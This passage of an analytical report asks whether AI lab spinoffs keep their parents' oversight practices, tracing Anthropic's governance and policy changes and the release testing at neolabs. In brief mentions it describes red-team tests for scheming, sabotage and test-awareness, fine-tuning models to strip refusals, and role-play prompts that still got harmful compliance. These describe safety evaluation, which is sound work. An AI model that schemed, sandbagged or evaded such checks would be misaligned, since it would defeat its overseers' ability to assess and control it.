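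The model leaves out changes firms make after founding. Suppose half of the firms that start with the practice drop it before their own employees leave to found spinoffs, and no firm takes it up later. With the assumptions in the first row, the share would be 29% after one generation and 14% after two, and would settle at about 7%. Inspections like those at drug plants would counter this loss by making firms restore what they had let lapse.

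The model also applies *r* to every spinoff of a parent with the practice, although only spinoffs that kept the practice would bear its cost. It treats *a* as fixed, but customers may start to expect a practice once most firms have it. A common practice could then sustain itself while a rare one died out, so the starting share would matter after all. Finally, the model counts a practice as either present or absent, so a firm that keeps its review committee but no longer lets it refuse anything would count as having kept the practice.

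## What did Anthropic keep from OpenAI, and what did it change?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the oldest large spinoff of a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models). Its founders left OpenAI, which later developed ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and in early 2021. Anthropic has published dated versions of its safety framework since 2023, and it had to tell American regulators who controls it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. We therefore know more about its oversight practices than about those of most spinoffs, although much of the evidence comes from the company itself.

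### Who left, and why

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names seven co-founders. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and Jack Clark had been policy director. Christopher Olah had led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who consulted for OpenAI, had studied how models improve as they grow.

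Benjamin Mann, an engineer who had also worked on GPT-3, joined Anthropic in January 2021. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the company's prospectus says he is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he does not share the founders' special voting power. For tracing routines, he still belongs with the founders, because several of them had built GPT-3 with him.

When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling AI as such. He said they disagreed about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and that arguing with someone else's vision was less productive than pursuing your own with people you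 trust.

Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), puts more weight on a struggle over who would control the technology. The two explanations are compatible, because people who distrust how a company makes decisions usually want to make the decisions themselves. But a dispute about caution should produce a company with stricter checks, while a dispute about control might only produce one with different people in charge.

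Unlike later accounts, the 2020 announcement can't have been adjusted to fit what Anthropic became. However, it was a polite statement by the company its founders were leaving, and the difference it predicted didn't last. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

Some of the founders also cared about safety before they worked at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah were at Google when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read paper on how AI systems might do harm by accident. Their caution is therefore at least partly due to sorting, since OpenAI hired people who were already cautious.

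### What the founders kept

Anthropic continued OpenAI's research on scaling. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers make it larger. If data and computing power are plentiful, the error *L* of a model with *N* adjustable numbers, or parameters, is approximately

L(N) = (c / N)^0.076

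where *c* is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of the remaining error. This is a small gain, but its regularity let developers estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying to train it. Four of the paper's ten authors became founders of Anthropic. Like the Duesenberg brothers with their engines, they were taking away something they had helped to create.

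The founders also kept the practice of training models from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Brown and Dario Amodei had worked on an early version, which OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published together in 2017. Anthropic was using the method on its own language models by 2022.

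Anthropic soon changed the method, though. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company had a model use a written list of principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. People still chose the principles and rated answers for helpfulness, but they no longer compared every pair of answers on harm. The founders don't seem to have quarreled with OpenAI about this, but a practice can change without a dispute when someone finds a cheaper way to do it.

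Controlled access to models is closer to an oversight practice. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own online service, where it could approve customers and cut off those who misused it. Anthropic has sold access to Claude in a similar way. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

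If Anthropic held Claude back for safety reasons, this is a rare example of an AI company following a cautious norm when doing so was expensive. But that explanation is Anthropic's own, and the company may have been too small at the time to run a popular product anyway.

### Who can overrule the managers

Anthropic's founders chose a different legal form from OpenAI's. When they left OpenAI, a nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its investors' profits were capped. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

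In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust exercises its power through the directors it elects and removes.

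The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's chair comes from global health.

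The legal form of this structure is new. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's claim that no public company has had a directly comparable one. But like OpenAI's structure, it puts people without a financial stake in a position to overrule investors. That position can be weak, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, whatever powers the Trust's share gives it.

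The founders' power protects the company from shareholders who want faster releases, but it offers no protection if the founders themselves decide that a check has become too burdensome. A researcher looking for an oversight norm would want to know whether the board's safety and risk committee has ever stopped a release, which the ownership structure doesn't show.

### Did OpenAI copy its spinoff?

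Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before releasing it or training more capable ones. OpenAI had no published safety framework of this kind when Anthropic's founders left, so they can't have brought it from there. OpenAI published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

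Anthropic (2026) says its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, in May 2024, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. OpenAI's came after three months, which fits imitation better, but the order of publication doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies resemble each other partly because they share a source: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR introduced the concept of such policies in 2023. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, so any inheritance here came partly through an organization that doesn't sell models.

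Governments were also asking for such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. In late October, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was setting up a preparedness team and drafting a policy on risk. It may have started this work before it saw Anthropic's policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. That summit probably explains the timing of DeepMind's framework better than Anthropic's example does.

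The frameworks' contents don't settle the question either. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, both companies worried about models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. But nine of the twelve published frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development. By Klepper's test, similarities this common are weak evidence that either company's framework derives from the other's.

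Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI's framework somewhat, if only by showing that a competitor could publish such commitments and stay in business. It is hard to say more without internal documents from OpenAI.

Better evidence of direct influence comes from September 2026. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower AI development, and Anthropic committed to one of its proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. He was responding to a specific proposal, so the two companies are unlikely to have arrived at it separately. Both may still have been reacting to the same public worry about their models, and the pledge doesn't show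 what the evaluators will be allowed to see or stop.

OpenAI has also moved towards Anthropic's legal form. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit still in control. It more likely did this to attract investors, which is harder with a cap on profits, than to copy Anthropic, and it could have chosen this form even if Anthropic had never existed.

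| Practice | OpenAI in late 2020 | Anthropic | OpenAI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on scaling | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Training from human feedback | Yes | Kept, with a model replacing people for ratings of harm | Kept |
| Access to the strongest models | Through its own service | The same | The same |
| Legal form | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, from 2025 |
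| Published safety framework | None | From September 2023 | From December 2023 |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | None | Pledged in September 2026 | Pledged in September 2026 |

A spinoff may therefore affect its parent's oversight even if it inherited little of that oversight. The studies of cars and chips mostly look for practices that spinoffs took from their parents. If they compared the two firms only once, years after the founders left, a practice that the parent had adopted from the spinoff could look like one the spinoff had inherited.

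### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had some effect. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous questions and answers. Earlier that month, though, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. The policy had already exempted it from having to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic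 called a minor revision.

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, changed the policy much more. It separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

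Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. For instance, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't settle how dangerous they were. A long laboratory trial didn't settle it either, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the American government had become less interested in AI safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

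Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the second row of the model of generations, in which a practice becomes rare because the firms that keep it fall behind.

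The argument has some force, but it rests on a prediction about a situation that the policy says "has not yet arisen". The argument also suits any company that would prefer not to stop, because each company judges its own carefulness and can nearly always find a competitor that looks less careful. If OpenAI reasoned the same way about Anthropic, neither would pause, even if both wanted to. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that take effect when it is confident that other developers are following the same measures. These could help if someone can verify what competitors do.

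Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, which is how a strict policy ought to work. It complains that uncertain results made it hard to persuade others. That explains why the policy failed to influence the industry, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic should be less bound by it.

The new version also added obligations to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of them in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

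Four more revisions followed by July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research among the recent changes. One way to cross the research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If models would normally become 9 times as advanced in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, at double the speed they would make two years' progress in one and become 9 × 9 = 81 times as advanced. By November, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet this definition. If it does, its plans include better security research, complete logs of its AI development and outside review. Anthropic still recommends a stricter standard, a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own or in the wrong hands, but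 won't commit to meeting it alone.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Mowshowitz objects that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

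Amodei seemed to promise more when the shares began trading on November 19. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. This is close to the pledge the company had dropped nine months earlier, but it is a chief executive's statement with no threshold or procedure. A firmer version may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

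### Disputed and undisputed practices

Anthropic is weaker evidence for disagreement theory than it first appears. As the theory predicts, its founders kept the research methods they did not dispute and changed the arrangements for controlling the company, which they seem to have distrusted. But the clearest accounts of what they disputed date from years later, when they already knew what they had changed, and the one prediction from 2020 was about products. Letters or minutes from 2020 showing what they had asked OpenAI to do differently would provide a much better test.

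The undisputed practices don't show much about inheritance either. The founders helped invent two of them at OpenAI, studying scaling and training on human feedback, and all the leading developers now do both. Controlled access is somewhat better evidence, because some companies publish their models instead. But it also protects a company's revenue, so Anthropic would have had reason to adopt it even if its founders had come from somewhere else.

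The case is more informative about how long a disputed practice lasts. The unconditional pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and a change of leadership doesn't explain why it ended. In 2026 all seven founders still held their special votes, Amodei was still chief executive, and the company had not yet sold shares to the public. The same people who had wanted a more cautious company decided that they couldn't keep the promise alone.

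Anthropic may have had good reasons for scaling back its safety policy, and a company that publishes such a change is easier to hold to account than one that quietly stops following its policy. But researchers who checked only whether Anthropic had a safety framework would have found one in both 2025 and 2026.

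## Do later startups founded by alumni of AI labs keep the labs' oversight practices?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before any AI developer had published a safety framework. People who left the large labs from 2024 on had more practices to copy, including written risk thresholds, release tests and work with outside testers. Many of them have founded research-led startups, which the press calls neolabs. Most are too young to show which practices they kept, and the few that have released a model provide only partial evidence.

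### How many neolabs are there?

Fortune (2026) defines these startups as frontier AI companies launched in the past two years, many of them by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other sources define the group differently, so their counts vary.

| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | Neolabs founded over two years |
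| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion | Startups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs, over three years |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | Funding since 2024, including robotics and AI for science |

Singh reports The Economist's figures in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, and Sina Tech reports those of Leonis, a venture capital firm, in *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The average neolab raised about $790 million in both counts, so Leonis didn't reach its higher total just by adding small firms. Radical Ventures is also an investor, and it backs several of the companies it describes in *The Rise of the NeoLab*.

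Radical found that more than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. But some neolabs are not spinoffs, because their teams came straight from universities. The founder of Flapping Airplanes, for example, was a doctoral student at Stanford, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Such companies would be a useful comparison group. If alumni bring oversight practices with them, their neolabs should have more of these practices than neolabs of similar size founded by academics.

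Nobody seems to have published a systematic study comparing oversight practices at AI labs with those at their alumni's startups, or tracing a practice from one to the other. There wouldn't be much to compare yet, because fewer than 35% of the 29 neolabs The Economist covered, or at most ten, had a commercial product.

### How Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab is one of the few neolabs to have released a model and explained how it decided to release it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded the company in February 2025. She brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. A group that large could rebuild much more of a routine than a lone founder could.

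However, several senior people soon left. The co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that five more people had left, including the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. He and another co-founder returned to OpenAI. Any practices the company inherited therefore had to continue without some of the people who had brought them.

Murati's company released Inkling on July 15, 2026, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work, run it and change it, and the company can't withdraw it later. This differed from the practice of OpenAI, her former employer, which has mostly offered its strongest models through its own service. But OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025, and there is no clear evidence that Murati had argued with her colleagues there about how to release models.

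Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the checks on Inkling and a smaller version. The company's staff tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply it. They also tried requests for other harmful content, including when the models could use tools. A third set of tests, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages, paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, which can show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

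Four outside organizations tested the models before release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make them break the company's rules for their behavior.
- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to get help with weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell when someone was testing them.

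The company says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed. The testers' own reports would be stronger evidence, because they could show what the testers had asked for and how much time they had.

Users can retrain a downloaded open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests, so its refusals offer little lasting protection. For its last check, Thinking Machines therefore trained versions of both models to comply with such requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests to see whether the refusals had been hiding a dangerous ability. The company found that these versions remained comparable to other open-weight models.

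### Did the fine-tuning test come from OpenAI?

This kind of test is the best candidate for an inherited oversight practice, because the company credits OpenAI with the framework for it. The company also cites *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers retrained one of OpenAI's open-weight models to be as dangerous as they could make it. That paper appeared almost a year after Murati left OpenAI, so she can't have learned its method while working there. However, OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 had already proposed testing models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Her team may have known the general idea from working at OpenAI and taken the details from the paper.

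Anyone could have read the paper. Thinking Machines also credits Anthropic, the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute with work on removing dangerous material from training data. It seems to have borrowed from whoever had published something useful, and its founders' years at OpenAI may have mattered mainly because they knew where to find such work.

Thinking Machines Lab's plan to release stronger models in stages also resembles OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The company would give online access first to a small group, then to the public, and only then consider publishing the weights. But the example it gives is Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organizations, which happened long after Murati's team had left OpenAI. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a single release date and lists both online access and downloadable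 weights, so the stages seem to be intended for later models.

### The missing stop conditions

Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The question is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available, but the answer depends on what other companies have released. If the best open-weight model can do 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, a new model that also does 30% would pass. If a careless competitor then released one that did 45%, the next model could do 45% and still pass. Anthropic's revised policy has a similar weakness, because the company's willingness to pause depends partly on its competitors.

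The company doesn't treat this comparison as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. On FORTRESS, a test of safeguards, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts, while the five other open-weight models in the model card scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests that were presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, and the company advises developers to add their own filters.

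Thinking Machines describes its approach as a high-level framework, not a complete release standard. It has promised a more detailed version covering evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, but has not yet published it. The questions left open by the current framework include what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what changes should halt the process.

The founders therefore have the tests but no published rule for what would stop a release, though one may exist inside the company. Because Inkling passed the tests, its release doesn't show whether anyone could have blocked it.

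### Eight companies compared

The table includes xAI and Mistral, which are older than most neolabs but also have founders from large AI labs. A dash in the table means that something is unknown, not that it is absent. Recursive Superintelligence is a different company from Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips.

| Company | Parent labs | Model released | Safety framework | Outside testing | Model card | Stated limits on self-improving systems |
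|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (left 2024) | Inkling (July 2026) | Outline, with details promised (2026) | Four organizations (2026) | Yes (July 2026) | None in its account of Inkling's release (2026) |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI (left 2024) | None (October 2026) | — | — | No model to describe (October 2026) | General aim of keeping safety ahead of capabilities (October 2026) |
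| xAI | Several, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2023) | Grok (since 2023) | Yes (2025) | — | Yes (April 2026) | Tests for loss of control, limits unknown (April 2026) |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta (2023) | Yes (since 2023) | Not on METR's list (2025) | — | Yes, for open models (2025) | — |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind (by 2024) | Beam (October 2026) | Yes (2026) | Gray Swan and Irregular (2026) | Technical report (2026) | Tests for loss of control, limits unknown (2026) |
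| Mirendil | Anthropic, earlier Google (left December 2025) | No product (June 2026) | — | — | No product to describe (June 2026) | — |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Google DeepMind (by May 2026) | None known (May 2026) | — | — | — | — |
| Discovery Loop | Google (left 2026) | None known (late 2026) | — | — | — | — |

A company that has published nothing may still test its systems every week. A company without a product has no model card to publish, and its managers may see little reason to write a public framework yet. The cells are blank mostly because the companies are young, so they shouldn't count as evidence that founders dropped their former employers' practices.

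For some of these companies, it is also difficult to decide which earlier employer counts as the parent. Mirendil's founders met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Klepper's usual rule would make Anthropic the parent, although one founder, Behnam Neyshabur, had spent more than five years at Alphabet, which owns Google. If Mirendil turned out to have weak oversight, that would be only modest evidence about what people learn at Anthropic.

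### What Reflection has published

Reflection AI provides the most material for comparison with Thinking Machines. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from DeepMind, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) devotes about 40 pages to safety, including tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and tests for loss of control. The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four categories under its Open Safety Framework. Two outside security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, also tested the model.

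Averaged over conversation turns and types of harm, Beam refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time, and it complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* also gives some evidence of a procedure for deciding on releases. It describes a safety post whose holder must check that every release meets the company's risk thresholds and act as a "critical gatekeeper", but it doesn't show whether that person can refuse a release that the founders want.

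The last days before Beam's release would have been a good time to observe Reflection's oversight practices. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported on October 6 that Beam was still in final safety testing and that Reflection planned to publish the weights later that month. The company released them on October 16. The testers may have found nothing serious, or the company may have fixed what they found. If they did report a problem in those ten days, a researcher could learn more about the company's norms from the messages that followed than from the whole technical report.

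Reflection AI's founders clearly broke with DeepMind, their former employer, on openness. DeepMind keeps its strongest models closed, while Reflection rejects "security through obscurity" and argues that AI safety needs open science instead of decisions by a few companies behind closed doors. This looks like the reversal we would expect if the founders had left over a dispute, but there is no record of what they had asked DeepMind to do before they left.

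### Companies with nothing to release

Safe Superintelligence fits disagreement theory better than the others. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and supported removing Sam Altman in 2023. Verdict reports that he later resigned because he disagreed with OpenAI's commercial direction. His new company sells nothing and describes its only goal and product as a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He reversed the practice he had objected to, but the company's caution is hard to judge because it has never had to decide whether to release a model.

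It also has few people who could have brought routines from a large lab. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates the startup's staff at around 50 and finds only two who are publicly identifiable as former senior staff of the three largest labs. Junior alumni could still know a good deal about how those labs ran their tests.

Mirendil wants to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher, so a limit on self-improving systems would be the most informative practice to look for there. Its founders came from a company whose safety policy treats automated AI research as a capability that needs stronger safeguards. If they took that policy for granted as part of the job, we would expect Mirendil to have some version of it. According to Dina, though, Mirendil's pitch is that the large labs keep self-improving AI for themselves and stop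 outsiders from building it. The founders' complaint may have been about who gets to use such systems, which doesn't tell us how carefully they think people should use them.

Recursive Superintelligence, which works on AI that improves itself, was seeking up to $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Its founder is Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of DeepMind, according to in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026).

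Discovery Loop aims to automate scientific research. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded it, according to Pearlman's *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* lists it as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, that had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people by late 2026. Dean can't have inherited this legal form from Google, which is an ordinary company. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to rely on other companies' models at first. If so, those companies' rules may limit what it can do more than its own policies do.

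### Founders who left before the frameworks

OpenAI and DeepMind adopted their safety frameworks on known dates, which allows a rough comparison between startups whose founders left before adoption and those whose founders left after. If founders carry frameworks with them, the second group of startups should be more likely to have one.

So far, startups have been more likely to have a safety framework if their founders left before their old labs had one. xAI and Reflection both have frameworks now. xAI's founders left their labs in 2023, before either OpenAI or DeepMind had a framework, and Laskin and Antonoglou had founded Reflection by March 2024, two months before DeepMind published its own. The founders of Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence, Mirendil, Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop all left later, and none of these companies is known to have published a complete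 framework.

The comparison suggests that whether a company has a model to release matters more at this stage than whether its founders had worked under a framework. It doesn't show that working under a framework puts founders off, because xAI and Reflection are older and have both released models. Laskin and Antonoglou may also have seen drafts at DeepMind, and some of the people who joined Reflection as it grew to about 230 may have brought the idea later.

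### Are alumni's companies more careful than others?

Large companies that were not founded by AI lab alumni also have safety policies. METR listed twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025. Six of them (Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati company G42) moved into AI from other businesses. Alumni of Google or OpenAI founded three of the others, Anthropic, Cohere and xAI. Having a safety policy is therefore weak evidence of where a company's founders used to work.

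The quality of the frameworks might still differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave most developers scores close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their published policies concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. Reflection's and Thinking Machines' tests have a similar focus. But nearly every developer has this gap, so it isn't evidence that the two startups copied the labs their founders left, either.

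The same evaluation found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Such changes make inheritance harder to trace, because the result depends on which version of a lab's framework researchers use for comparison. Someone who left Anthropic in 2025, for example, had worked under a promise to pause that the company dropped the following year. If that person's startup made no such promise, it would match Anthropic's current policy on this point but not the 2025 policy.

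The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their practices as well as their policies. Anthropic, a spinoff of OpenAI, came first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, and Google DeepMind was the only other company in the top group. Since that group also includes OpenAI and a division of Google, being a spinoff isn't what separates the most careful developers from the others. Lab alumni also helped to found xAI, but it received a D in the index a year earlier, the same grade as Meta.

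The institute also sends companies a questionnaire. It includes 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release and three on how companies use their models internally. A researcher studying inheritance could send the same questions to neolabs with founders from different labs, to neolabs founded by academics and to the parent labs. The questions on internal use would be especially helpful because they apply even to a company that hasn't released anything.

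### Promises and laws

Companies may also adopt similar practices because someone outside requires them. xAI and Mistral both signed the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, and the timing suggests it was acting on the promise rather than on anything its founders had learned at their old labs. Mistral, however, was not on METR's list in 2025. Most of the neolabs in the table didn't exist when the companies signed.

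Belonging to an industry group can create similar pressure. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up to work on safety, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. A startup that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had $50 million in annual revenue would need a report but no framework, and it wouldn't need the report if it never released the model. Safe Superintelligence could become such a company, since Nvidia invested $5 billion in it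 in July 2026 and promised it early access to new chips.

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, whatever the developer earns. Developers of these models must meet the law's duties and can choose to follow a code of practice that calls for a safety framework and, in many cases, outside evaluation.

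Reflection may well fall between the two thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed for basic training is six times the number of parameters active at once, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Beam, that gives

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

which is about a third of the European threshold. But Reflection then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and learned from its scores. That comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip averaged 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a tenth of its peak speed in a common number format, this stage added 6.6 × 10²⁴ and brought the total to about 10²⁵. If regulators count all of that work, European law could explain why Reflection has a framework and outside testers. Beam almost certainly stayed below California's threshold.

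By the same formula, Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, would cross the European threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines doesn't give the number in its model card, but several of the card's headings, such as the provider's legal name, methods of distribution and data provenance, closely match the European code's form for documenting models. The founders more likely took the layout from that form than from OpenAI.

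### Shared testers and ready-made policies

Outside testers bring their own methods to each client. Apollo Research, which looked for scheming in Inkling, has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan and Irregular have worked with several large labs. Two companies that hire the same tester may get similar tests and write similar reports, even if their founders never worked together. However, alumni may know which testers to hire from their time at a lab, which would be a small form of inheritance.

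A new company can also start from an existing document. METR (2025) has published a safety and security framework that refers to the European code and has headings for independent assessors, risk responsibilities and the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". A founder could adapt the document in an afternoon, but creating that culture would take much longer.

Customers influence oversight most at companies that sell to other businesses. A bank that wants to build on an open-weight model may ask for safety results before its lawyers approve the model. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to ask for such results, so its controls depend more on its founders and investors. Because startups face so many outside pressures, the practices founders bring from their old labs may have only a minor influence on public documents but a larger one on decisions that outsiders don't see.

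### Fewer safety demands, or weaker models?

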